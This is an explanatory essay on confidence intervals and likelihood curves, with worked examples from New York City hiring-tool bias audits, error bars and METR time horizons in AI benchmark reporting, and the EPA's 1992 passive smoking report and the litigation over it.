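The rule doesn't require an interval for any of these figures. The words "statistically significant" appear only in the provision that lets an employer use test data instead if it has too few records of real applicants for "a statistically significant bias audit". The rule doesn't define that phrase, and its meaning is unclear because significance is normally a property of a difference between groups, not of an audit.

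The published summary must include the number of applicants in each group as well as the rates. Readers can use these figures to reconstruct the counts, apart from rounding, and draw a curve for every ratio.

### The four-fifths rule

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, but readers usually compare the ratios with 0.8. That benchmark comes from the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). A practice has an adverse impact if it disadvantages a group, whether or not the employer intended it.

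A ratio below 0.8 doesn't prove unlawful discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, calling the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". Simply comparing a ratio with 0.8 also leaves out the guidelines' exception for gaps that rest on small numbers and aren't statistically significant. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a study of discrimination by AI agents, found one ratio below 0.8 among 34, and warned that the four-fifths comparison doesn't account for sampling error and readily flags small samples.

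The rule's federal standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former EEOC leaders disagree and argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the relevant provisions as enforceable. The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the guidelines. National Law Review reported that the federal agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and that other agencies could keep using the guidelines. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers would still be liable for disparate impact. New York's requirement to publish impact ratios would also remain in force because it is city law.

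### An impact ratio of 0.73

In an invented example, a tool selects 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 22 of 50 from group B. The selection rates are 60% and 44%, so the impact ratio is 0.44 / 0.60 = 0.73, which fails the four-fifths rule.

A ratio can't fall below zero but has no fixed upper limit, so its curve is lopsided. Statisticians therefore usually work with the ratio's logarithm, whose standard error here is √(1/60 − 1/100 + 1/22 − 1/50) ≈ 0.179. To get an interval, you divide and multiply 0.733 by e^(0.179z), with the same z as before. The 90% interval runs from 0.55 to 0.98 and the 95% interval from 0.52 to 1.04.

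A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. The employer would prefer to report the 95% interval, which includes 1, while a rejected applicant's lawyer would prefer the 90% interval, which doesn't.

On the confidence curve, a ratio of 1.0 has a p-value of 0.08, which is moderate evidence against equal treatment. A ratio of 0.54 is just as compatible with the data and would mean that the tool selects group B at just over half the rate of group A.

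A ratio of 0.8 has a p-value of 0.63, so the data are weak evidence on whether the tool's true ratio is above or below the benchmark. An auditor could conclude with only 69% confidence that it is below 0.8. Ten times as many applicants with the same selection rates would give a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.82, which easily rules out equal treatment but still includes 0.8.

### The unknown baseline rate

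Drawing a likelihood curve for the ratio takes an extra step, because a ratio alone doesn't determine the probability of the data the way a single harm rate does. A ratio of 0.8 could mean selection rates of 50% and 40%, or 10% and 8%, and the observed counts would have very different probabilities under each pair.

Let p be group A's true selection rate and r the true ratio, so that group B's rate is r × p. The likelihood is then proportional to

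p⁶⁰ (1 − p)⁴⁰ × (rp)²² (1 − rp)²⁸.

The likelihood depends on two unknowns, r and p, but the audit is only about the ratio r. A profile likelihood removes p. For every value of r, the auditor finds the p that makes the data most probable, records the likelihood there, and divides it by the highest likelihood over all values of r and p. The resulting curve is called a profile because it traces the outline of the likelihood surface as seen from the side.

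If r is 1, both groups have the same rate, and the best-fitting value is the pooled rate, 82 of 150 (54.7%). If r is 0.8, the best-fitting rates are 58.8% for group A and 47.1% for group B. The table gives the results for several ratios, with p-values from the logarithm method.

| True ratio | Best-fitting rate for group A | Relative profile likelihood | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.3% | 0.15 | 0.03 |
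| 0.6 | 62.0% | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| 0.73 | 60.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 58.8% | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 56.8% | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 54.7% | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The data favour a ratio of 0.8 over equal treatment by about five to one, but barely favour 0.73 over 0.8. The profile curve also gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 1.02, which differs slightly from the logarithm method's because both are approximations.

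Unlike the curve for a single pass rate, the profile curve loses information. It reduces four counts to a curve about one quantity, so a reader who wants the difference between the selection rates, 16 percentage points here, has to go back to the counts. It also treats the baseline rate as if it were known to be the best-fitting one, which makes the curve somewhat too narrow in small samples. If a second audit covers the same tool and the same baseline rate applies to both, multiplying the two profile curves isn't quite right, because each may have used a different best-fitting p. Publishing the counts avoids these problems.

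### Twenty-three categories

The illustrative audit in DCWP's rule covers 2 sex categories, 7 racial or ethnic categories and 14 combinations of the two. In each of these three sets, the most selected group has an impact ratio of 1 by definition, which leaves 20 ratios to interpret. The lowest is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selected 7 of 17 of them, compared with 215 of 412 white men.

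The only ratio below 0.8 in the illustration is very weak evidence of unequal selection. Its 95% interval from the logarithm method runs from 0.44 to 1.40, and equal treatment has a p-value of 0.42. If the tool had selected one more woman from that group, the ratio would have been 0.90. Black men pass the four-fifths rule at 0.806, with 95 selected of 226, but their interval is 0.67 to 0.96 and equal treatment has a p-value of 0.02. The evidence of unequal selection is therefore much stronger for the group that passes than for the group that fails, the opposite of what a reader would conclude from the ratios alone.

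The rule handles small groups crudely, by letting the auditor leave out the impact ratio of any category with less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary justifies this and still gives the group's number of applicants and selection rate. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) notes that this exemption comes from the implementing rules, not the statute. In the illustration, the exemption would cover the women with the 0.789 ratio. Reporting a very wide curve would be more honest than leaving the ratio blank, because it would show that the tool could be treating the group badly without the audit detecting it.

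Making twenty comparisons also raises the chance that some group will have a low impact ratio by luck alone, and no single curve shows this. Suppose a tool selects applicants at random, with a 50% chance for everyone, and there are 14 groups of 50 people. On average, the highest group selection rate will be about 62% and the lowest about 38%, for an impact ratio of 0.61. About six of the 14 groups will have ratios below 0.8. With 1,000 people in each group, the lowest ratio would typically be about 0.90.

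Part of this comes from the definition of the impact ratio, which divides each group's rate by the highest rate in the sample. That highest rate is usually a bit inflated by luck. The ordinary formulas for intervals assume that the auditor chose the comparison group before seeing the data, so they exaggerate the evidence for a gap.

Readers can partly correct for the number of comparisons. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of comparisons, so with 20 ratios each interval needs a confidence level of 99.75%. For the Black men in the illustration, that interval is 0.61 to 1.06, which includes 1, the ratio for equal treatment. A full curve already contains the 99.75% interval, but readers of a report with only 95% intervals have to calculate it. Because the correction is strict, someone worried about missing real discrimination might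 reasonably refuse to use it.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions, all screened by models from the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if the ratio of selection rates was below 0.8 and the difference was significant at the 5% level. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions. The share of positions flagged fell from 17.6% to 10.6% for Black applicants and from 6.1% to 0.8% for Hispanic applicants. Bommasani and colleagues add that the uncorrected figures may be equally relevant to enforcement, since the EEOC can investigate particular employers.

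Pooling the data until every group is large can hide adverse impact in individual positions. Across all positions, the pymetrics models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. With so many applications, the 95% interval would extend only about half a percentage point on either side, if each application counts as independent. The curve would be a narrow spike well above 0.8, and it would not show that 10.6% of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants. Local Law 144 permits audits that pool several employers' data, so a published audit could easily have this problem.

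### Drawing curves from published audits

Gerchick and colleagues found 116 bias audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and released a dataset that includes applicant numbers and selection rates where the audits gave them. Anyone could use it to draw curves for many real hiring tools. They also describe an earlier collection of 13 audit reports, in which 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. Without the curves, it's hard to know how many of those passing ratios are like the 0.806 for Black men.

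The curves would be more approximate for scoring tools, because the profile calculation above treats the groups as independent. The groups' scoring rates depend on each other because the median comes from the same applicants, so if more of one group score above it, fewer of the others can.

Missing data is a bigger problem, because applicants often don't report their race or sex. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Gerchick and colleagues show that many tools could be violating the four-fifths rule once the missing people are counted. In the invented example, suppose 15 more members of group B had left the question blank. If the tool selected none of them, the ratio would be 0.56, and if it selected all of them, 0.95. The curve for the 150 known applicants would be the same in both cases.

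Twenty curves are also a lot to read for a job applicant who wants to know whether a tool is fair, and the number multiplies if the tool sorts people into several classes, because the rule requires separate calculations for each class. A simpler option is to mark the doubtful results. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) prints impact ratios with 95% intervals and puts a dagger beside any whose interval contains the pass mark. The study also reran its models with different computer arithmetic and compared 60 pass-or-fail verdicts on gaps between groups. Of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained the pass mark, 6 changed, and none of the other 43 did. The split was made after the fact, but it suggests that the dagger identifies fragile verdicts reasonably well. Which results get a dagger still depends on the choice of 95%, and an auditor who preferred fewer daggers could use 90%.

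For Local Law 144 audits, adding an interval to each row of the existing table would probably provide most of the benefit of a curve. Readers who want a different confidence level can calculate the interval from the counts already in the table.

### What academic evaluations report

Researchers who test hiring algorithms don't have to follow the city's rule and could report uncertainty however they like, but they usually don't report it. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (August 2026), Wilson, Kang and colleagues reviewed 22 academic studies that used 21 fairness metrics between them. Of 28 reported sets of results, 21 gave only point estimates. Four gave some measure of variability for every result. One of these used confidence intervals, and three used standard deviations or standard errors with plots of the distribution. The remaining three sets gave a measure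 of variability for only some results. The sample came from an existing survey of research on algorithmic hiring, so it doesn't show how often commercial auditors report intervals.

Wilson and colleagues consider plots of the full distribution of results the most informative option, and say that intervals and standard errors give much less detail. Such plots are different from confidence curves, and their case study shows the difference. They reanalysed an experiment in which a language model ranked equally qualified résumés for real job descriptions, and calculated a ratio between white men's and Black men's selection rates for each job. The average ratio was 0.763, with a 95% interval from 0.759 to 0.768, but the individual ratios ranged from 0.042 to 1.

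A confidence curve for that average would also be a narrow spike. It would correctly show that the average is below 0.8, but not that about 45% of the individual ratios were 0.8 or higher, or that some were close to zero. The average should also be read with caution, because each ratio divides the lower rate by the higher, so chance alone would pull the average below 1.

The share of cases that counted as discriminatory fell from 55% to 21% under a second threshold, 0.666, which was based on statistical significance. That drop is far larger than sampling error could explain. A reader with the whole distribution could apply either threshold or a different one.

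They recommend that evaluators report how severe a harm is, how much the estimate could vary by chance, and how much the result depends on weak knowledge or debatable assumptions. Their proposed "AI Risk Report Card" puts these on one page, in language for non-experts, and ends with an overall rating. The example card rates the résumé-screening model "very high risk". The rating is much easier to read than a distribution, but it discards most of the detail they praise distributions for keeping. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the card is useful.

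## Error bars in AI laboratories' charts

Many charts of AI benchmark scores now include error bars, the thin lines on either side of a score that show its uncertainty. The length of a bar depends on the confidence level, which AI developers often don't state.

In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026), Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, looked at charts that developers had recently posted online. Nearly all the error bars seemed to extend one standard error each way. If the estimates follow a bell curve, such a bar is a 68% interval, so almost one in three misses the true value. For the example of 700 passes in 1,000, the bar would run from 68.6% to 71.4%, about half the length of the 95% interval. Arawjo argues that readers treat these bars as almost certain to contain the true value and so become overconfident about which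 model is better.

Google DeepMind gave the accuracy of a mathematics system plus or minus its standard error. Scale AI, a data company that runs leaderboards, printed a "±" figure that its full leaderboard called only a "range". Anthropic described its bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which gives the method but not the confidence level. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labelled its bars as standard errors in only two views of an interactive chart. The one exception Arawjo found was a chart from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has labelled 95% intervals, although Arawjo thought the bars were almost too faint to see. One researcher happened to notice these examples, so they don't show how common each practice is.

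System cards, the technical reports that developers publish with new models, also refer to error bars in their text. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model's net accuracy on factual questions was slightly below that of Mythos 5, but "within error bars". Readers need to know the bars' confidence level to interpret this, because a gap that lies within 95% bars can easily lie outside 68% bars.

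Most academic benchmark papers don't include even an unlabelled error bar. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, drawn from 46,114 articles published at six major venues between 2018 and 2024, and found that researchers rarely did statistical testing. People often cite the review as finding that only 16% of the papers ran statistical tests, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines the figure more exactly as the share that used either uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues warn that they may have missed benchmarks that industry laboratories released without peer review. The 16% therefore describes academic papers and can't be applied to system cards.

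### METR's intervals

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an AI model is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert takes, which is usually much longer than the AI takes. METR gives each model about 230 tasks, mostly in software, with several attempts at each. It then fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% is a success rate and is unrelated to the confidence level of the interval around h.

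METR calculates that interval by bootstrapping. It builds many new datasets by drawing at random, with repeats, from the real one. It draws families of similar tasks, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. It then refits the curve to each dataset, and the 95% interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

The intervals are very wide. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR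 added to the chart in May 2026.

METR acknowledges in the January note that "time horizon is not precise", and the note's author had no idea whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The error bars had historically extended by a factor of about two in each direction, and they widened as the best models came close to solving the whole set of tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that only 19 of the software tasks were longer than eight hours and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time. This left few failures from which to estimate how much longer a task would have to be for the model to fail. METR now warns on its chart page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

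METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the title continues that they "are getting harder to measure". METR still labels its intervals. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a METR pilot experiment published on November 30, includes a 95% interval for an estimate that one AI model gave researchers a 1.8-fold speed-up over an older one.

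Readers can't reliably calculate an 80% or 99% interval for a time horizon from the 95% one, so a full curve would add information. They can work out the other intervals for 700 passes in 1,000, because that interval is symmetrical. For Opus 4.5's time horizon, the top of the interval is 4.2 times the estimate, while the bottom is the estimate divided by 2.7. Someone who assumed a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale and took the middle of the interval would put the horizon at about 6 hours 5 minutes, more than an hour above the estimate. METR could supply the rest of the curve with almost no extra work, since its bootstrap has already produced the horizons needed. It also publishes its data and code, so an outsider could draw the curve, though few readers of the chart are likely to.

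### Choosing a level to suit a claim

The table shows how many standard errors the interval extends on each side of a normally distributed estimate at five confidence levels, and the results of two invented safety tests.

| Confidence level | Standard errors on each side | Upper bound on the harm rate after 4 harmful outputs in 1,000 | Interval for the increase from 10 to 22 per 1,000, in percentage points |
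|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.99 | 0.57% | 0.6 to 1.8 |
| 80% | 1.28 | 0.67% | 0.5 to 1.9 |
| 90% | 1.645 | 0.80% | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| 95% | 1.96 | 0.91% | 0.1 to 2.3 |
| 99% | 2.58 | 1.16% | −0.2 to 2.6 |

In one test, a model gives 4 harmful outputs in 1,000 independent trials, and the regulator's limit is a harm rate of 1%. Four is too few for the bell-curve method, so the bounds come from the exact method used in the red-team examples. The model passes at 95% confidence, where the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.91%, but fails at 99% confidence, where the bound is 1.16%.

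The confidence curve gives a one-sided p-value of 0.029 for a 1% harm rate. The upper bound reaches 1% at about 97% confidence, so the model meets the limit only at confidence levels below that.

The other test looks for a different kind of harm. An old version of the model gave 10 harmful outputs in 1,000 trials, and the new version gave 22. The increase is 1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.56. The 95% interval is entirely above zero, so the test detects an increase at that level, but the 99% interval includes zero. The p-value for no change is 0.032.

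A developer with both results would look best by reporting the harm rate at 95% confidence and the increase at 99%. It could then accurately write that the model meets the 1% limit and that there was no statistically significant increase in the other harm. A critic could swap the levels and write, just as accurately, that the model had not been shown to meet the limit and that there was a statistically significant increase in the other harm.

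The likelihood curves show that the evidence is about equally strong in the two cases. The result of 4 in 1,000 is 10.5 times as probable at the best-fitting harm rate, 0.4%, as at the 1% limit. The 10 and 22 harmful outputs are 10.4 times as probable at the best-fitting pair of rates as if both versions have the same rate. The developer would be requiring stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

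The developer can also do this without changing the stated level by choosing between one-sided and two-sided intervals. The upper bounds in the table are one-sided, and the model passes with them at "95% confidence". The exact two-sided 95% interval for 4 in 1,000 is 0.11% to 1.02%, which includes the 1% limit, so the same model would fail. A one-sided bound is reasonable here, but the report has to specify which kind was used.

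Bars can also mislead people who compare two models by checking for overlap. In the test with 10 and 22 harmful outputs, bars of one standard error run from 0.7% to 1.3% and from 1.7% to 2.7%, and don't overlap. The 95% bars run from 0.4% to 1.6% and from 1.3% to 3.1%, so they overlap even though the 95% interval for the increase excludes zero. If two independent estimates have equal standard errors, the p-value for their difference is about 0.16 when their one-standard-error bars just touch and, as Arawjo notes, about 0.006 when their 95% bars just touch. Lengthening the bars to 95%, as he recommends, would reduce false claims of a lead but also hide some real differences. A chart that compares two models should give an interval for the difference.

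None of this shows that the laboratories chose their bars to mislead anyone. Plotting one standard error is a common habit, and short bars don't always help a developer. They make its lead on a benchmark look more secure, but they also make an increase in harmful outputs look more certain. A developer that repeatedly switched levels to suit its claims would be more suspicious, but Arawjo's examples contain no evidence of that. A curve would stop such switching, but so would a rule that fixed the level and type of interval before testing, and a single interval is easier to read. The main advantage of the curve is that a regulator who wants a different level doesn't have to ask for it.

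### What a full curve leaves open

A developer that published full curves could still slant the results by making other choices before drawing them.

Developers often use another language model to judge whether each response is harmful or correct. Such judges can be biased, for example towards longer or more confident answers, and with enough responses a biased judge produces a narrow confidence curve centred on the wrong value. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated significance tests on raw judge scores and found too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with human raters, which is when researchers feel safest relying on it. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, in which people score a small sample of the responses and the analysis uses their scores to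 estimate and correct the judge's bias.

When a model attempts each task several times, the analyst has to decide whether the error bar should reflect variation in the attempts, the tasks or both. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose there were 90 such tasks, split evenly among the three groups, with six attempts at each, and the model succeeded half the time on the mixed ones. Its overall success rate would be 50%. If the analyst resampled only the attempts, the standard error would be 1.2 points. Resampling the tasks as well would raise it to about 4.5 points, because a different set of tasks could easily have included more that the model always fails. Anthropic's phrase "within problems" suggests the narrower calculation, but Arawjo couldn't tell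 what the company had computed.

A confidence curve depends on the statistical model used to draw it. In the test with 4 harmful outputs in 1,000, the simple bell-curve formula gives 99.9% confidence that the rate is below 1%, while the exact method gives 97%. A developer could publish the whole bell curve and still overstate the evidence that the rate is low.

The problem is larger for time horizons. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes although it succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It had failed every task lasting two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down at shorter lengths too. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, shows that better performance can even lower the estimate. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours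 to 9, because the fitted curve would have been steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

METR tried about a dozen ways of fitting the data for Opus 4.6, and the estimates from the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5. Using only the private tasks, which a model is less likely to have seen in training, cut the horizon estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR also found a mistake in its method, and correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR says that estimates from reasonable choices generally fall inside its 95% intervals, which is reassuring but partly due to how wide the intervals are.

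Those intervals also treat the human completion times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the times, which widened the intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. METR's estimates can also change a lot when it changes the tasks. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

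**The axis.** The upper half of the interval for Opus 4.5 is about five times as long as the lower half on an ordinary scale, but only about one and a half times as long on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. Both scales are valid, but the ordinary one makes the estimate look much less certain on the high side. A logarithmic scale can also suggest that every tenfold increase is equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A developer can also hide a small difference between harm rates by drawing the axis from 0% to 100%. On a chart ten centimetres wide, 0.4% and 1% would be 0.6 millimetres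 apart, though a reader could at least see which scale the developer used.

A curve gives no information about tests that a developer keeps private. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know that something is missing. METR's own chart also has gaps. It lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a time horizon. METR says that it has limited capacity and publishes an estimate once it has one it can stand behind.

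### Gradient plots in evalstats

Arawjo's free software, evalstats, takes a spreadsheet of test results and chooses a suitable method for calculating intervals. It corrects for multiple comparisons, gives intervals for the differences between models, and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals for tests of fewer than 100 items, because simulations showed that these intervals are often inaccurate at that size.

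By default, evalstats calculates 95% intervals and draws gradient plots, which Arawjo chose partly because they had done better than ordinary error bars in experiments with readers. In a post on error bars, Arawjo proposes a version nicknamed a "smudge plot", which shows the 95% interval as a solid block. The colour fades to 20% opacity at the ends of the 99% interval and 2% at the ends of the 99.9% interval. The software can calculate all three intervals by the same method, and the plot takes up little more room than an ordinary bar.

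This works well for the increase from 10 to 22 harmful outputs. Zero falls in the faded part of the plot, at about three-quarters of full opacity, so readers can see that the data are not very compatible with no change but don't rule it out. A developer couldn't hide the increase by switching to a 99% interval, because the plot already shows that interval.

An error bar that is solid across the 95% interval and fades beyond it works less well for the 4 harmful outputs in 1,000. The two-sided 95% interval ends at 1.02%, so the 1% limit is just inside the solid block and looks exactly as plausible as the best estimate of 0.4%. A confidence curve would show a large difference between them. Arawjo suggests that starting the fade at 90% might be better, which would put the limit in the faded part. He also mentions in a footnote that the software could estimate and plot the full confidence distribution,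 which contains the intervals at every level. Users can change the default level for their whole analysis, so a report that uses evalstats still has to state the level.

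## The 90% interval in the EPA's passive smoking report

In the 1990s, tobacco companies accused the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of picking a confidence level to get the result it wanted. The agency's report on passive smoking and lung cancer gave 90% intervals where its critics expected 95%. The companies sued, and a federal judge sided with them. Readers can calculate the interval at any level from the published figures and check how much the choice mattered.

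EPA's *Respiratory Health Effects of Passive Smoking* (1992), issued in January 1993, concluded that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer and that these cancers kill about 3,000 American nonsmokers a year. Part of the evidence came from 30 studies of women who had never smoked, most of which compared the wives of smokers with the wives of nonsmokers. EPA first adjusted each study's result downwards, because some women who say they never smoked actually did. It then pooled the 11 American studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The pooled relative risk was 1.19, with a 90% interval from 1.04 to 1.35. A relative risk of 1.19 means that the smokers' wives had a 19% higher risk of lung cancer, and a relative risk of 1 would mean no difference.

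### Recomputing the interval

The calculation uses logarithms, as it did for the impact ratios in hiring audits. The natural logarithms of 1.04 and 1.35 are 0.039 and 0.300. Their midpoint is 0.170, which converts back to a relative risk of 1.185 and matches the published 1.19 apart from rounding. The interval extends 0.130 on each side of the midpoint. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way, so the standard error is 0.130 / 1.645 = 0.079.

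The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side instead, which gives 0.170 ± 0.155, or 0.014 to 0.325 when calculated from the unrounded values. Converting back gives 1.01 to 1.38.

| Confidence level | z | Interval for the logarithm | Interval for the relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.28 | 0.068 to 0.271 | 1.07 to 1.31 |
| 90% (published) | 1.645 | 0.039 to 0.300 | 1.04 to 1.35 |
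| 95% | 1.96 | 0.014 to 0.325 | 1.01 to 1.38 |
| 99% | 2.58 | −0.035 to 0.374 | 0.97 to 1.45 |

The 95% interval also excludes 1, but barely. Rounding in the published limits can't change this, because even the least favourable rounding leaves the lower end at about 1.009. The interval first includes 1 at about 97% confidence. EPA's one-sided p-value for the pooled estimate was 0.02, which is about 0.04 two-sided and still below the usual 0.05. So EPA did not need the 90% level to make its main American estimate statistically significant.

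The confidence level did matter for individual studies. The largest American study had 35% of the total weight and a relative risk of 1.28. Its 90% interval runs from 1.03 to 1.60, but its 95% interval would run from 0.99 to 1.67. No other American study had a 90% interval entirely above 1, so none of the 11 was significant at the 95% level, which critics emphasized. But this lack of significance is weak evidence of safety, because by EPA's calculation seven of the 11 studies had only about a 20% chance of detecting a relative risk of 1.5, which is well above the pooled estimate.

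Nine of the 30 studies worldwide found a significant increase by EPA's one-sided test. With 95% intervals, six remain significant. If passive smoking had no effect, the chance of six or more such results would still be only about 1 in 12,000, because the stricter level halves each study's chance of falsely showing a significant increase.

### The charge and the defence

According to *EPA Post Hoc Statistical Tests*, a post on the lawyer's blog Schachtman Law, the companies alleged that EPA had switched from 95% to 90% intervals without explanation and had devised its methods to reach a result it had already chosen.

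The EPA replied in *Setting the Record Straight* (1994) that it was using a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase in risk. An increase is significant at the 5% level in such a test exactly when the lower end of the two-sided 90% interval is above 1. The 1992 report had given this reason for its 90% intervals in a brief note.

EPA argued that it could rule out a protective effect in advance because active smoking causes lung cancer and secondhand smoke is chemically similar. For bronchitis, pneumonia and ear infections in children, it had less prior evidence from smokers, so it used two-sided tests and 95% intervals in those parts of the report. It had also used 90% intervals in earlier cancer assessments, including those for radon, nickel and dioxin.

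This is a reasonable defence, but a one-sided test can hide a surprising result. A large Chinese study found a relative risk of 0.78, with a 90% interval from 0.63 to 0.96, so living with a smoker apparently reduced the risk. EPA's table gives its one-sided p-value only as "greater than 0.5". The agency thought that smoke from cooking and heating had masked any effect of tobacco smoke, and it put the study in its lowest category of usefulness. That explanation is plausible, but readers who saw only the p-value wouldn't know that the result needed explaining.

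EPA released drafts for outside review in 1990 and 1992, and says that it used one-sided tests for lung cancer in both. This doesn't answer the companies' charge that it changed the level of its intervals, because a draft could combine one-sided tests with 95% intervals. EPA's rebuttal doesn't give the level of the drafts' intervals, so both claims could be true. If EPA did change the level after seeing the results, it should explain why, even if the new level was defensible.

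Some readers also mistook the confidence level EPA had used. Fontham (1994), a medical journal article with further results from the largest American study, quoted EPA's 90% interval of 1.04 to 1.35 as a 95% interval, which made the pooled evidence look stronger than it was.

### The lawsuit

Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and other tobacco businesses sued the EPA over the report in June 1993. R.J. Reynolds's lawyer said, "The EPA has put politics over science" (Los Angeles Times, *Tobacco Firms Sue EPA Over Secondhand Smoke Finding*, 1993). The companies had an obvious financial interest. In 1995, the district court let the case continue partly because striking down the report could revive their sales and discourage further restrictions on smoking. The industry also ran an advertising campaign against the report. But some scientists with no ties to the industry thought the EPA's statistical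 standard was too low, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Faults EPA Findings on Secondhand Smoke Impact*.

In July 1998, Judge William Osteen ruled that the EPA had broken the law by leaving the tobacco industry off an advisory committee. He struck down the report's chapters on lung cancer but not those on children's respiratory illness. He also criticised the statistics, writing that the EPA's "normal methodology and its selected studies" had not shown a statistically significant association between secondhand smoke and lung cancer.

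If "normal methodology" means 95% intervals, the claim is true of each American study on its own but false of the pooled estimate in the final report. Whether 95% was normal for EPA is also debatable, given its earlier cancer assessments.

An appeals court set the ruling aside in December 2002 without deciding whether the science was sound. Widener (2002), in *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA*, explained for a unanimous panel that the companies could challenge only a final agency action with legal consequences. The law behind the report let EPA conduct and publish research but expressly barred it from regulating, so the report imposed no obligations and Osteen had no jurisdiction over the case. The panel didn't need to address EPA's other argument, that Osteen had intruded on its scientific judgement.

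### What a curve would have shown

On the full confidence curve for the American studies, relative risks of 1 and 1.40 both have a p-value of 0.03, so a 40% increase in risk is as compatible with the data as no increase. On the likelihood curve, the data are about ten times as probable at the best estimate as at a relative risk of 1, which is moderately strong evidence but far from proof.

If the report had printed either curve, readers could have seen that the 90% and 95% intervals both exclude 1 and that the 99% interval doesn't. The dispute over 90% and 95% would then have been much harder to sustain. In this case readers could also have calculated the other intervals from the published one, but Osteen's ruling suggests that people don't always do the calculation, even when a lot depends on it.

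A curve would also have drawn attention to the size of the risk, which was much less certain than its existence. The wives of nonsmokers breathe other people's smoke too, at work and elsewhere, so comparing the two groups understates the total effect. To correct for this, EPA used measurements of cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. It estimated that nonsmokers living with a smoker had 1.75 times as much cotinine as other nonsmokers. If risk rises in proportion to exposure, the relative risk compared with breathing no tobacco smoke at all is

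(1.75 − 1) / (1.75 / 1.19 − 1) = 1.59.

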